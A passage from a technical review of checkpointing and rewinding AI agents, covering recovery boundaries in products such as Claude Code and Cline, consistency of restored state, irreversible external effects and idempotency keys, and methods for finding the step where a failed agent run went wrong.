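Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, reviewed 12 agent systems that offer checkpoints and sorted them by what they mainly restore.

| Boundary | What a rewind restores | What it leaves as it was | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | Conversation, progress through the task, results so far | Files and running programs | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| Workspace files | Project files, and in some products the conversation | Running programs, installed software, files outside the project | Claude Code, Cline |
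| Whole machine | The machine's files and the memory of its running programs | Anything stored elsewhere | E2B, DeltaBox |

A boundary lower in this table can leave out state that a higher one includes. If the harness runs on one machine and the agent's tools run in a sandbox on another, a snapshot of the sandbox contains all of its files and processes but none of the conversation. An operator who restored only the sandbox to step 11 would leave "amounts are in dollars" in the context.

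A boundary can also be too wide. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a complaint that undoing one agent's work in Cursor, a programming tool, also reverted the work of unrelated agents. People's work could be lost in the same way. If a colleague fixed an invoice template in the project folder while the agent was at step 25, restoring the whole folder to step 11 would remove the fix.

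### Restoring files and conversation separately

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each user prompt, and its rewind menu can restore the files, the conversation or both. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes the same three choices for Cline, a programming agent that works inside a code editor. Cline copies the project's files after every tool use into a Git repository separate from the project's own.

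If the user started the whole migration with one prompt, Claude Code has only one checkpoint, from before step 1. Cline has a checkpoint for every step that used a tool, so the operator could return to the end of step 11.

The two products also differ in which file changes they can undo. Claude Code tracks changes that the agent makes to files with its editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. If the agent writes the conversion script with an editing tool and then runs it to produce a file of converted charges, a rewind removes the script but leaves the file of charges. The developer documentation lists an exception for files that the editing tools had also changed.

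Several other kinds of change usually survive a rewind in Claude Code:

- edits by most subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts
- edits that the user makes by hand or in another session, unless they affect the same files
- changes to linked files, which Claude Code skips with a warning that gives their number

Cline avoids the problem with shell commands by copying the complete state of the project's files, regardless of what changed them. But a restore probably also reverts a colleague's later edits, which Claude Code would mostly leave alone. An operator who works alone in the folder will usually prefer Cline's approach, while in a shared folder Claude Code's is less likely to destroy someone else's work.

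Cline claims that with checkpoints the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", and recommends them as a safety net for letting the agent act without approval. This is reasonable for project files. But an agent with automatic approval could also send the email at step 31, which restoring the project folder would not undo.

Some products also don't restore certain files inside the project. Roo Code, another programming agent, excludes database files, logs, build output and configuration files that may contain secrets. If the migration's new database were a file in the project folder, Roo Code would restore the old conversion script and leave the wrong charges in the database. Hermes, a general-purpose agent that Wu and colleagues examined, skips files larger than 10 MB.

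The choice of what to restore is easy to get wrong. Cline's introductory guide, *IDE*, recommends that beginners restore the files and keep the conversation. This works if the agent understood the task but made a mistake in the code. In the migration, the mistake began in the conversation, so the agent would probably write the same script again if it kept the conversation. The rewind function in Claude Code's toolkit, which developers can use to automate rewinds, also restores files and leaves the conversation intact.

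### When the restored parts do not fit together

In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call a state consistent if it could have occurred in a correct run without failures. So if one program's state shows that it received a message, the sender's state must show that it sent the message. A consistent state doesn't have to be one that actually occurred.

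Restoring the migration's conversation and files to the end of step 11, but not its long-term memory, breaks this rule. The memory still contains "amount_unit = dollars", which the agent saved at step 13. No correct run could contain the result of step 13 after finishing only step 11. The agent will see the claim again the next time it reads its memory.

An inconsistent state can also make a true statement misleading. Suppose the conversion script at step 20 omits customers with accented names. At step 22 the agent fixes the script, tests it and notes "test passed, no customers missing". If the operator then restores only the files to step 20, the faulty script comes back but the note remains. The note is true of the script from step 22, but the agent will probably assume it describes the current script and skip the test.

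Parts of the state from different moments can still be consistent. A memory from step 18 fits a conversation from step 20 if the agent neither read nor changed its memory in between. But restoring everything to the same position in the event log is simpler than checking this for every part. Causes come before their effects in the log, so a state computed from the first 32 events can't contain an effect without its cause. Files and databases, which the harness can't compute from the log, need copies tied to a log position.

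### Taking a snapshot while programs keep running

When several programs run at once and nobody can stop them, copying them all at a matching moment is harder. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), compare this to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too large for one picture, the photographers can't all take theirs at the same instant, and the birds keep moving, but the pictures should still combine into a meaningful whole.

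A snapshot of a running system can be wrong if its parts are copied at different times. For example, two programs might pass a single token back and forth. If someone copies the first program's state while it holds the token, and copies the connection between the programs after it has sent the token, the snapshot shows two tokens. If someone copies the connection before the token is sent and the first program's state afterwards, the snapshot shows none.

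Chandy and Lamport solve this with a special message called a marker. Their method assumes that each connection delivers messages in the order they were sent.

1. One program copies its own state. It then sends a marker on every outgoing connection, before any further messages.
2. When another program receives its first marker, it copies its own state before reading anything more from that connection. It then sends markers on its own outgoing connections.
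3. On its other incoming connections, it also saves any messages that arrive after it copied its state and before the marker on that connection.

A message sent after the sender copies its state must arrive after the marker, so the receiver's copy can't include it. The snapshot also includes messages that were still in transit, because the receivers saved them. The snapshot may not match the system at any single instant, but it is a state the system could have been in.

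A harness with one agent seldom needs markers, because it can copy everything between steps. Background programs and parallel agents make this harder. Suppose a second agent prepares invoices while the migration is running and has read "amounts are in dollars" from a shared memory. If the operator rewinds only the migration agent, the invoice agent's context still contains a fact that the restored memory has no record of. The invoice agent must also be rewound to a point before it read the fact, and so must any third agent that has used its invoices.

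When programs make their checkpoints independently, rewinding one can force others to rewind too, in a chain that can reach back to the start of the work. Elnozahy and colleagues describe this problem, known as the domino effect. Agents that share a memory should therefore make their checkpoints together, or the harness should log which agent read what.

### How often a rewind leaves a mismatch

Wu and colleagues describe the state after a rewind as a combination of three things. In simplified notation, if c is the time of the checkpoint and r the time of the rewind, the agent continues from

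A(c) + B + W(r)

A is everything inside the recovery boundary, as it was at time c. B is the rest of the agent's own state, which may be current, freshly restarted or rebuilt from another source. W is the outside world at time r. If the operator rewinds the migration's conversation and files the next morning, A returns to its state at the end of step 11, while the long-term memory in B stays as it was at the end of step 40. Finance's inbox, which is part of W, is in its state that morning and may contain a reply.

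Five kinds of fault can follow a rewind. Wu and colleagues looked for them by running 347 benchmark tasks, mostly command-line or database work, on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run they picked one checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own rewind function and checked what no longer matched.

| Fault | Example in the migration | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
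| The checkpoint lacks something that later steps need | The rewind leaves "dollars" in long-term memory | 67.2% |
| The checkpoint's parts come from different moments | "Test passed" stands next to an older script | 28.2% |
| The restored state relies on something outside that has changed | The notes name a finance contact who has since left | 11.4% |
| Repeating a step gives a different result | A random check of records finds a damaged one the first time and misses it the second | 67.7% |
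| The agent no longer knows about an external effect | The context doesn't mention the report that finance has received | 2.3% |

A language model marked the parts of each run where a change could affect the task's outcome, and only faults in those parts counted. The shares therefore measure how often a rewind left a mismatch that could matter, not how often the agent then produced a wrong result. Wu and colleagues also checked every run by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported faults were real and that the program had missed almost none.

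The high share for repeated steps is weaker evidence of faults in the rewind itself than the other four rows. The steps after the checkpoint were repeated up to three times, and a run was counted if a repetition took a different path in a part that mattered. A live model often takes a different path when it repeats steps, and an operator who rewinds to correct an error wants it to.

The results for the five systems follow from their boundaries. These percentages come from the paper's counts, with 347 runs per system:

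| System | Missing part | Parts from different moments | Outside change | Different result | Unknown effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

LangGraph and CrewAI save their own state at a single moment, so its parts are consistent, but they don't save the files. Hermes and Cline restore files, but can combine them with a conversation from a different moment. Hermes always restores the chosen version of the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline's 72% would probably be much lower if the operator always restored files and conversation together.

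E2B copies the sandbox's files and running programs at the same moment, which removed both kinds of internal mismatch. This result supports saving the whole machine when a task runs entirely inside it, even though doing so uses more resources.

Wu and colleagues point out that the table is not a ranking, because the systems create checkpoints at different times. CrewAI had no outdated assumptions about the outside world because its checkpoint came at the start of the task, before the agent had learned anything that could become outdated. Returning to that checkpoint would also discard all the work. The share of unknown external effects was low because few of the tasks changed anything outside the sandbox. An agent that sends emails and makes payments would probably have this problem far more often.

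Careful wording can prevent some of the mismatches with the outside world. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in the agents' saved state whose meaning depends on when someone reads them, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If the migration agent notes "use the current export", the note may refer to a different file after a rewind. A note that says "use the export from 3 October, 14:00" still refers to the same file, and if that file is gone, the agent at least gets an error.

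### Why the email stays sent

The report to finance is outside every boundary because the company's mail server delivered it to someone else's inbox, which the harness doesn't control. Elnozahy and colleagues cite a printer that can't undo a printed character and a cash machine that can't recover money it has handed out.

In crash recovery, this is called the output-commit problem. The standard approach is that before a system releases any output, it makes sure it can recover the state that produced it. If the harness saves everything up to step 30 before it sends the email, a crash can't return the agent to a point where the email makes no sense. The same survey recommends saving every input before using it, because the outside world may not be able to send it again.

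But this only partly helps with a deliberate rewind. After a crash, the operator wants to continue the old run, so the recovered state should agree with the email. An operator who rewinds to step 11 wants to abandon the steps that produced the email. The agent then continues from a state with no record of the email, even though finance has a report with wrong amounts.

Saving more often doesn't remove the gap between an effect and its record. Wu and colleagues tested this with 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They caused a failure between the external action and the record of its completion. When the record came after the action, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent could repeat an action that had already happened. When the record came first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip an action that had never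 happened. Neither order is safe, but these counts don't measure how often such failures occur, because the researchers placed the failure at the worst possible moment.

### Request identifiers, and why a rewind defeats them

Many online services prevent duplicates with request identifiers, or idempotency keys. The client attaches a unique code to a request, such as "transfer $500, request 8c1f". The service stores the code with the result. If the same code arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of making a second transfer.

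Identifiers on writes help agents too. Wang and colleagues cite two 2026 benchmarks. In *UndoBench*, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. In *LIMBO*, putting an identifier on every write reduced the share of duplicates from 28% to 4%.

The method depends on the client sending the same code again. An ordinary program can save the code before the first attempt and reuse it. If the language model writes the code as part of its tool call, rewinding to before the call removes the code from the context, and the model generates a new one. The bank receives a request with code 8c1f and later one with code 27ab, both valid, and pays twice. The wording of the request may also change, so the bank can't reliably detect the repeat by comparing the texts.

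Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B. They simulated a bank that rejected repeated identifiers, and placed the checkpoint after the agent had verified the payment but before it made the transfer. All 10 runs that went back to the checkpoint paid twice, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The sample is small and covers one model, but the result is consistent with how the identifier is produced. The experiment didn't test a harness that supplied a stable identifier, so it doesn't show how many duplicates that would have prevented.

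A search across 12 agent frameworks also found reports of related problems in every one, such as resent emails and repeated charges. These reports show that the problem is widespread, but some describe ordinary retry bugs that have nothing to do with rewinding.

It would be better for the harness to create the identifier. An identifier based on the step number is unreliable, since the second attempt at the migration may reach the report at step 29 instead of 31. One based on the purpose, such as "migration 7, report to finance", would be the same in both attempts. However, the developer has to name these purposes in advance, which is difficult if the agent can decide whom to write to.

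### Logging the intention and the result

A better log has two entries for each external effect. The harness writes the intention and the identifier before it sends the request, and the result after the service replies. If a crash occurs between them, the log contains an intention without a result, which shows that someone has to check whether the effect happened. With a single entry, the harness would have guessed, and in Wu and colleagues' test the guess was nearly always wrong.

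A service may have carried out a request even if no reply arrives, because the reply can get lost afterward, as Wang and colleagues point out. The harness should use the identifier to query the service and treat the outcome as unknown until it gets an answer. If the service can't be queried, a person has to check.

The right action also depends on why the agent went back:

| What the log contains | After a crash | After a deliberate rewind |
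|---|---|---|
| No intention | Send the request when the agent reaches it | Send the request when the agent reaches it |
| An intention without a result | Ask the service what happened | Ask the service what happened |
| An intention and a result | Return the recorded result | Tell the agent about the earlier effect and decide whether it needs a correction |

The last row matters most in the migration. After a crash at step 32, the harness can return the recorded confirmation that finance received the report. If it did the same after a rewind to step 11, finance would never get the corrected report. Sending the new report as if it were the first would leave finance with two conflicting reports. Khan's Resume Contract would allow this, since it limits an effect to once per branch. The most useful second email would mention the first and say that its amounts were 100 times too large.

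The agent can write that email only if it knows about the first one. The event log still records that the agent sent the report, but after the rewind that event no longer counts toward the agent's state. External effects still exist after a rewind, so the harness should compute a separate list of them from the whole log, including the abandoned steps, and add the relevant entries to the restored context.

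Zheng and colleagues propose a program between the agent and its tools that would make part of this decision. It would log each irreversible call and, after a restore, have a second language model compare new calls with the logged ones. If only details such as the identifier or the time differed, the program would return the recorded result. If the recipient or amount differed, it would block the call, show the earlier entry and require the operator to start an explicit fork. The program would presumably block the corrected report, giving the operator a chance to add an explanation. Zheng and colleagues have not implemented the program, and the second model could misjudge the calls.

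A rewind can also restore an approval that has already been used, so the service that accepts approvals should keep its own record of used approvals where the rewind can't change it.

### Delaying effects and making up for them

Some effects can be delayed. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that collects outgoing effects and releases them only after the whole task has been checked. In the migration, the report from step 31 would stay in the outbox until after step 40. If someone noticed the wrong amounts by then, the operator could delete the report along with the rest of the failed attempt.

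An agent can't delay a question if it needs the answer to continue. And delaying helps only if the check detects the error, which comparing the old and new figures would not do here.

Once an effect has left the system, the remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as refunding a payment or cancelling an order. Wang and colleagues describe Planarian, which records a compensating action for each change on a remote system and runs these actions during a rewind. This works only if such an action exists and succeeds. A refund can fail, for instance, if the customer has closed the account.

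Compensation also leaves traces that a true rewind would not. Finance will have read two emails and may already have copied the wrong amounts into a forecast. The correction should therefore go out as soon as someone finds the error, without waiting for the second attempt to reach step 31.

To send such corrections, the operator has to know which effects depended on the error. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every external effect to the records that justified it. With these links, the operator can start from the outdated billing guide and list every email, payment and order that relied on it.

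## Choosing the point to return to

An operator who has just discovered the migration's wrong charges knows that the final state is bad and presumes that the state before step 1 was sound. They have to choose a checkpoint between the two without yet knowing that the error came in at step 12.

### When a checkpoint counts as known-good

A known-good point is a checkpoint for which there is evidence that the error had not yet entered the state. This is a stricter standard than being recent or having no known fault. Suppose the agent loads the first customer records at step 25:

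| Checkpoint | What the operator knows | State in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Latest, end of step 40 | Nothing is newer | Every charge is wrong |
| No known fault, end of step 24 | The database has no wrong charges yet | The plan, the script and the memory entry all assume dollars |
| Known-good, end of step 11 | Nothing in the context, notes or memory mentions a unit | Sound |

Until someone noticed the charges, all 40 checkpoints had no known fault, so the absence of complaints is very weak evidence. Better evidence can come from three sources:

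- **A passed test.** It counts only if the test would have failed with the error present. A test that expects 4999 to become 49.99 would have failed, but a comparison of the old and new figures would not.
- **A human check.** A person can read the context, notes and memory as they stood at the checkpoint. This is much easier once the symptom is known, because the reader can look for any mention of a unit.
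- **A comparison with an outside source.** A customer's old invoice for $49.99 would settle the question. The source has to be right, however, and the outdated billing guide was also an outside source.

Evidence that a checkpoint is good applies only to the part of the state that was checked. A passed test of the conversion script gives no information about long-term memory, and a checkpoint without the unit error may contain other errors.

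### Too late costs more than too early

If the operator returns to a point after the error, the error stays and the new attempt fails, but returning to a point well before it makes the agent repeat sound work. The table assumes that every attempt from a sound checkpoint succeeds, and that the operator notices any failure and then returns to the end of step 11.

| Return to the end of | Steps run in total | Outcome |
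|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 35 | Correct, with 6 sound steps repeated |
| Step 10 | 30 | Correct, with 1 sound step repeated |
| Step 11 | 29 | Correct |
| Step 12 | 28 + 29 = 57 | Correct on the second attempt |
| Step 24 | 16 + 29 = 45 | Correct on the second attempt |

One step too early costs one extra step, while one step too late costs 28. In general, suppose the operator is choosing between the ends of steps k and k − 1, and p is the probability that step k introduced the error. The later point saves one step, but with probability p it leads to another attempt of 41 − k steps. The earlier point is therefore cheaper if

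p > 1/(41 − k)

For step 12 the threshold is 1 in 29, so even a 4% suspicion that the later point is bad justifies going back one step further. The threshold rises toward the end of a run, where a failed attempt is short. These figures make the later point look better than it is, because they assume that someone notices the second failure.

### Searching by halving

If the operator can tell whether a checkpoint is sound, they don't have to inspect all 40. They can check the middle one, discard half of the candidates, then repeat with the rest. Programmers use this method to find the change that broke a program. In an example from Git's documentation, a search with about 10,900 versions left needs roughly 14 more checks.

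| Check | End of step | Result | Steps that may contain the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Bad | 1–20 |
| 2 | 10 | Good | 11–20 |
| 3 | 15 | Bad | 11–15 |
| 4 | 12 | Bad | 11–12 |
| 5 | 11 | Good | 12 |

Six checks are always enough to locate a fault in 40 steps, because six can distinguish 64 possibilities, whereas five can distinguish only 32. This holds if every check is reliable and the fault persists once introduced.

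Halving treats every step as equally likely to be faulty. But in *BISCEPTER*, Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) found that in 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects, half of the faulty changes were in the newest 0.69% of the project's history. They therefore choose each check to halve the estimated probability of where the fault lies, rather than the number of changes. This reduced the number of checks by 25.75% on average.

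For agents, the weights would instead favor early steps, because errors tend to occur there. Wang and colleagues found a median error position 18% of the way through a run, so the first check in a 40-step run should probably be near the end of step 7. The saving would be small, since an unweighted search would need only six checks.

Some checkpoints may be impossible to test, perhaps because the harness has deleted their copies of the files. Git lets the user skip these, but if the fault began at one of them, the search can only produce a list of checkpoints where it might have begun. An operator should then return to the last good checkpoint before the skipped ones.

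### When the check is a live re-run

The operator can't always tell whether a checkpoint is good by reading it. They can instead run the agent from that checkpoint and check whether the job succeeds, but the model's replies vary, so a run from a good checkpoint can still fail. Suppose runs from a good checkpoint succeed 80% of the time and runs from a bad one never succeed.

In the worst case, the error is in step 40, and the search checks the ends of steps 20, 30, 35, 37, 38 and 39, which are all good. With one run per check, all six checks are correct only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). With three runs per check and a majority vote, each check is correct 89.6% of the time, and all six are correct 52% of the time.

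If a bad checkpoint never leads to success, a majority vote wastes information, because one success is enough to show that a checkpoint is good. A good checkpoint is then misread only if all three runs fail, and all six readings are correct 95% of the time. But if the agent recovers from a bad checkpoint in 20% of runs, accepting a checkpoint after one success lets a bad one through 49% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority vote.

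Google has the same problem with software tests that sometimes fail even when the code is correct. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, treat a pass as fully reliable and a failure as doubtful. They observe that if every check is repeated a fixed number of times, raising that number eventually stops improving accuracy but keeps adding computation. Their method keeps a probability for each suspect change, updates these after every run, and picks the next check where their running total reaches one half. They tested it on more than 13,000 broken tests and report that it found the faulty change more accurately than ordinary halving.

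In the migration, suppose that only steps 11 to 14 remain as suspects and the operator runs the agent from the end of step 12:

| Result so far | Step 11 | Step 12 | Step 13 | Step 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| One failure | 42% | 42% | 8% | 8% |
| Two failures | 48% | 48% | 2% | 2% |
| One success | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A failure makes steps 13 and 14 less likely but doesn't rule them out, so a later success can still correct a misleading result. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) extends the method to checks that can err in both directions and whose error rates are unknown. That situation is closer to an agent that sometimes recovers from its own mistakes.

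Unlucky failures do limited harm because they move the search toward earlier checkpoints, which are still sound. The greater drawback is the number of steps that live runs take. With one run each, the five checks in the halving search table would take 132 steps, while starting the migration over takes 40. The second check, from the end of step 10, would also have finished the job if it had succeeded. For a single repair, the operator should use checks that take less work, such as reading the memory at each checkpoint. Halving with live runs makes sense when the company wants to know the cause.

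### An error that disappears and comes back

Agents sometimes correct themselves for a while. Suppose that at step 18 the agent sees an old invoice and changes its plan to cents. At step 26 it reads its memory entry from step 13 and changes the plan back to dollars. If the operator judges each checkpoint by the plan or the agent's latest conclusion about the unit, the checkpoints look like this:

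| End of steps | 1–11 | 12–17 | 18–25 | 26–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |

The search finds step 20 good, 30 bad, 25 good, 27 bad and 26 bad. It identifies step 26 as the cause, so the operator returns to the end of step 25, where the memory entry is still present. Every check is accurate, but the run has two places where a bad checkpoint follows a good one. Halving always finds one such place, and here it finds the later one.

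The operator can avoid this by checking the whole state, including both memory and the conversation. The memory entry is present at every checkpoint from step 13 on, so this check finds steps 12 to 40 bad, and the search leads to step 11. The check won't help if the agent also deletes and later recreates the entry.

### Letting a model find the step

An operator can also give the record of the failed run to a language model and ask which step caused the failure. Models have been poor at this. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), the best reported accuracy for naming the exact step was about 14% on Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs. *FALAT* (2026) attributes many mistakes to models that blame a later consequence instead of the decision that led to it. For a rewind, choosing a step that is too late is worse than choosing one that is too early, because the restored state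 already contains the error.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adds that where an agent went wrong is often ambiguous even to human annotators. Under a common definition, a step is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adapt, would have turned failure into success. *DeFA* (2026) illustrates this with a run in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the wrong count. The program identifies step 16 as decisive, which matches the benchmark's annotation. An operator could therefore return to the end of step 15 and keep the table.

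In these two systems, a model only estimates what the correction would have done. Shah's program instead reruns the agent many times from each step and measures how often the bad outcome disappears. A rerun from step 5 of the migration also gives the agent another chance to get step 12 right, so step 5 will seem to matter even if it was harmless. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which reruns still have a measurable effect. In the migration this is step 12, so the operator would return to the end of step 11.

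If there are too few runs to detect the effect at step 12, the rule will usually pick an earlier step, which is the safer mistake. Shah validated the method on small artificial examples with a planted cause, and the demonstrations use simulated tools. How well the method works on long runs with real tools is unknown.

### A set of steps with a guarantee

If no method can reliably identify a single step, a range of steps may be more useful. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a range of consecutive steps containing the decisive error at a chosen rate, such as 80%. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest one from which the system can't recover. The method needs a collection of failed runs in which this step is already labelled.

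1. A model gives every step a score for how likely it is to be the decisive error. The score of a stretch is the sum of its steps' scores, divided by the length of the run.
2. In each labelled run, the software starts with the last step and adds earlier ones until the stretch includes the labelled error. It notes the score of that stretch.
3. It sorts these scores and picks a threshold. With 99 labelled runs and a target of 80%, this is the 80th smallest score.
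4. In a new failed run, it again works backward from the last step, and stops before the score would exceed the threshold. The operator returns to the point just before the first step in the stretch.

The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new run is like the labelled ones, the score at which its stretch would include the error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is among the lowest 80 with a probability of 80%. For n labelled runs and a target of 1 − α, the exact bounds are

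1 − α ≤ P(the stretch contains the error) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The guarantee holds even if the model's scores barely distinguish good steps from bad ones, but the stretches are longer.

The method requires that the new run could just as well have been one of the labelled ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. A company that changes its model, tools or type of task can't rely on its old labels. The 80% is also an average over all failures, so the rate could be much lower for silent errors such as a wrong unit. The method also assumes that each run has a single decisive error. Two of the three scoring models that Feng and colleagues tested had the correct final answer in their prompts, and an operator usually doesn't have that answer.

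The software can also work forward from step 1. When errors come early, this gives a person fewer steps to read. It doesn't help with a rewind, because those steps always begin at step 1, and returning there means starting over.

On the 184 runs of Who&When, where errors also tend to come early, the backward method ruled out only 12% of the steps at the 80% target. In a 40-step run, that would put the return point near the end of step 5.

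Feng and colleagues tested recovery on artificially damaged runs of a multi-agent system that solved school mathematics problems. They made three versions of the collection, with most errors early, in the middle or late. In each version they took 100 failed runs, went back, gave the agents the failed attempt with a warning about its mistakes, and let them continue. These are the shares of problems solved:

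| Most errors | Return to the likeliest step | Return to the start of the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 77% |
| In the middle | 67% | 68% |
| Late | 71% | 75% |

The differences are within the margin of error, which is 4 to 5 points for each figure. When the error occurred in the middle of a run or late in it, the stretch went back far enough in 81% and 82% of runs, respectively, close to the target. The likeliest step went back far enough in 86% of runs in both cases, although this method had no guarantee. The model that scored the steps had been trained on the same kind of artificial error, so picking one step probably worked better here than it would on real failures.

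When errors occurred early, returning to the start of the stretch meant repeating 90% of the steps. A full restart would have taken only slightly more work, but the experiment doesn't include one. With the guarantee, an operator knows how often a rewind will go back far enough, but there is no evidence yet that the guarantee leads to more finished tasks.

### Asking for an earlier memory in ordinary language

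A user of a personal assistant doesn't know which step or version to ask for, and is more likely to write "undo what I told you about the Paris trip". *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system designed to match such requests to a version. The system extends Google's Agent Development Kit.

ChronoMem saves a snapshot of the agent's entire long-term memory at every write, with a short description of what changed. When an undo request arrives, it searches these descriptions by keyword and by similarity of meaning, then merges the two ranked lists. A separate ranking model reorders the best candidates, and ChronoMem restores the top one. From then on, the agent can read only the restored version.

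To test the matching, Su and colleagues adapted two collections of long interactions, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. They wrote undo requests from the collections' annotations and had a model rephrase them without dates or version numbers.

| Method | LoCoMo, exact version | LoCoMo, in the top five | MemoryAgentBench, exact version | MemoryAgentBench, in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 9.3% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 44.6% |
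| Meaning only | 8.7% | 23.6% | 12.7% | 46.4% |
| Both, merged | 12.0% | 28.1% | 24.3% | 53.8% |
| ChronoMem | 20.5% | 38.9% | 33.4% | 60.2% |

The paper's text gives 39.4% instead of 33.4% for exact matches on MemoryAgentBench, and 65.2% instead of 60.2% for the top five. By either exact-match figure, ChronoMem picked the wrong version most of the time. Showing the user five candidates would help, but on LoCoMo the list would omit the right one in 61% of cases.

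The requests themselves may cause part of the difficulty. "Undo the update about the unit" resembles the description of the version that added the unit, but the user wants the version before it. Many of the misses were close. On MemoryAgentBench, 58% of the chosen versions were apparently within two of the right one. Real requests may be easier because people can mention dates, but they may also be harder because Su and colleagues discarded any request that didn't point to a single version.

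They then tested whether the agent could answer questions as if the later events had never happened. The agent first took in the whole history and then received the undo request. The table gives the range across three models:

| Method | LoCoMo, F1 score | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to go back, memory unchanged | 0.9–2.8% | 0–1.2% |
| Full history in the context, with the same instruction | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
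| Search for relevant memories, no restore | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

F1 measures the overlap in words between the answer and the correct one. ChronoMem scored highest with every model on both collections. It also did best on summaries of the history, though all the scores there were low. This supports removing later material from the agent's view instead of telling the model to ignore it. Full history is a fairer comparison than the first row, which exaggerates the benefit because scores that close to zero suggest that the model lacked the information to answer.

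The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Small models handle long contexts poorly, and a current large model might be much better at ignoring later events. The matching results don't depend on these models, because the search and the separate ranking model do the matching. A large model might also match requests better if it read the list of versions itself, but Su and colleagues didn't test this.

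The system gave the right answer more often than it chose the right version. This can happen because a neighbouring version often contains the same fact, and a version that is too late may also contain it. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the rewind removed what the user wanted removed. Su and colleagues planned to count answers that relied on later facts but didn't report the count. They also didn't test the system with the correct version supplied by number, which would have shown how many of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong version.

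Restoring a snapshot is easier than choosing the right one, since the software loads exactly what it saved. But ChronoMem deletes all later versions when it restores a snapshot, so a user can't simply switch back after a wrong match. As long as wrong matches are more common than right ones, a system like this should show the user what would change before restoring anything, and keep the later versions on a separate branch.

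## Whether rewinding improves the outcome, and what to carry over

A full rewind removes a false belief along with everything the agent later learned about it. After a rewind to the end of step 11, the migration agent no longer believes that amounts are in dollars, but it also has no record that this belief was false, so it may rely on the outdated billing guide again.

The harness can prevent this by adding a carried-over note, a short text about the abandoned attempt, to the restored context. The operator can write the note, or the agent can write it just before rewinding. In the experiments so far, agents that rewound with a note usually finished more tasks than agents that carried on from the failed state. In one experiment, agents that rewound without a note did worse than agents that never rewound.

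### What a note may contain

| Statement from the failed attempt | After a rewind to step 11 | Carry it over? |
|---|---|---|
| "The billing guide is wrong. The database stores a charge of $49.99 as 4999." | Still true | Yes |
| "The conversion script is finished and tested." | The script no longer exists | No |
| "Loading the customer records failed." | True only of that script and those tables | Only with the conditions |
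| "Finance has received a report with wrong amounts." | Still true, because the email is outside the recovery boundary | Yes |

A note that an assumption about the old database proved false is safe to carry over, because the rewind doesn't change how that database stores amounts. Carrying over a claim about the agent's own files is dangerous because the rewind may have undone the work it describes, and an agent that reads "the script is finished" may not write the script again. The useful part of such a claim can often be kept as a record of what happened, for example "the first script kept accented names intact by reading the file as UTF-8".

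The harness should collect notes from the whole event log, as it does for external effects, so that a second rewind doesn't drop them. Suppose the operator rewinds to event 32 and the harness logs the note as event 122. If the second attempt also fails and the operator returns to event 32 again, the harness rebuilds the state from events 1 to 32 only, which leaves out the first note.

### An agent that decides when to go back

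*AgentRewind* tests a system that saves the agent's context and files together at every model call. The agent has two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints and summarizes what the agent did after each. The other lets the agent pick a checkpoint to return to and write a note, which might contain refuted hypotheses and other approaches to try. The software then restores the context and files to that checkpoint and inserts all the notes written so far as a single system message.

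The main test was MettleBench, a collection of 82 engineering tasks that the same team adapted from five existing collections. Each task has a fixed sequence of 5 to 12 requirements that the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, a program checks it against the requirements and describes only the first unmet one. A run ends when the work meets every requirement, or when five submissions in a row fail at the same one.

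These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| After a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Rewind with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, rewinding beat continuing by 25.6 points but starting over by only 9.8, so an agent could get most of the benefit by starting over, which needs no checkpoints. With the smaller model, rewinding's 8.1-point lead over starting over was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.10). The comparison with starting over also isn't quite fair, because a program assembled the restart notes from the checker's output, whereas the rewinding agent wrote its own notes. The restarting agent also had to begin again after every rejection, even if a small repair would have been enough.

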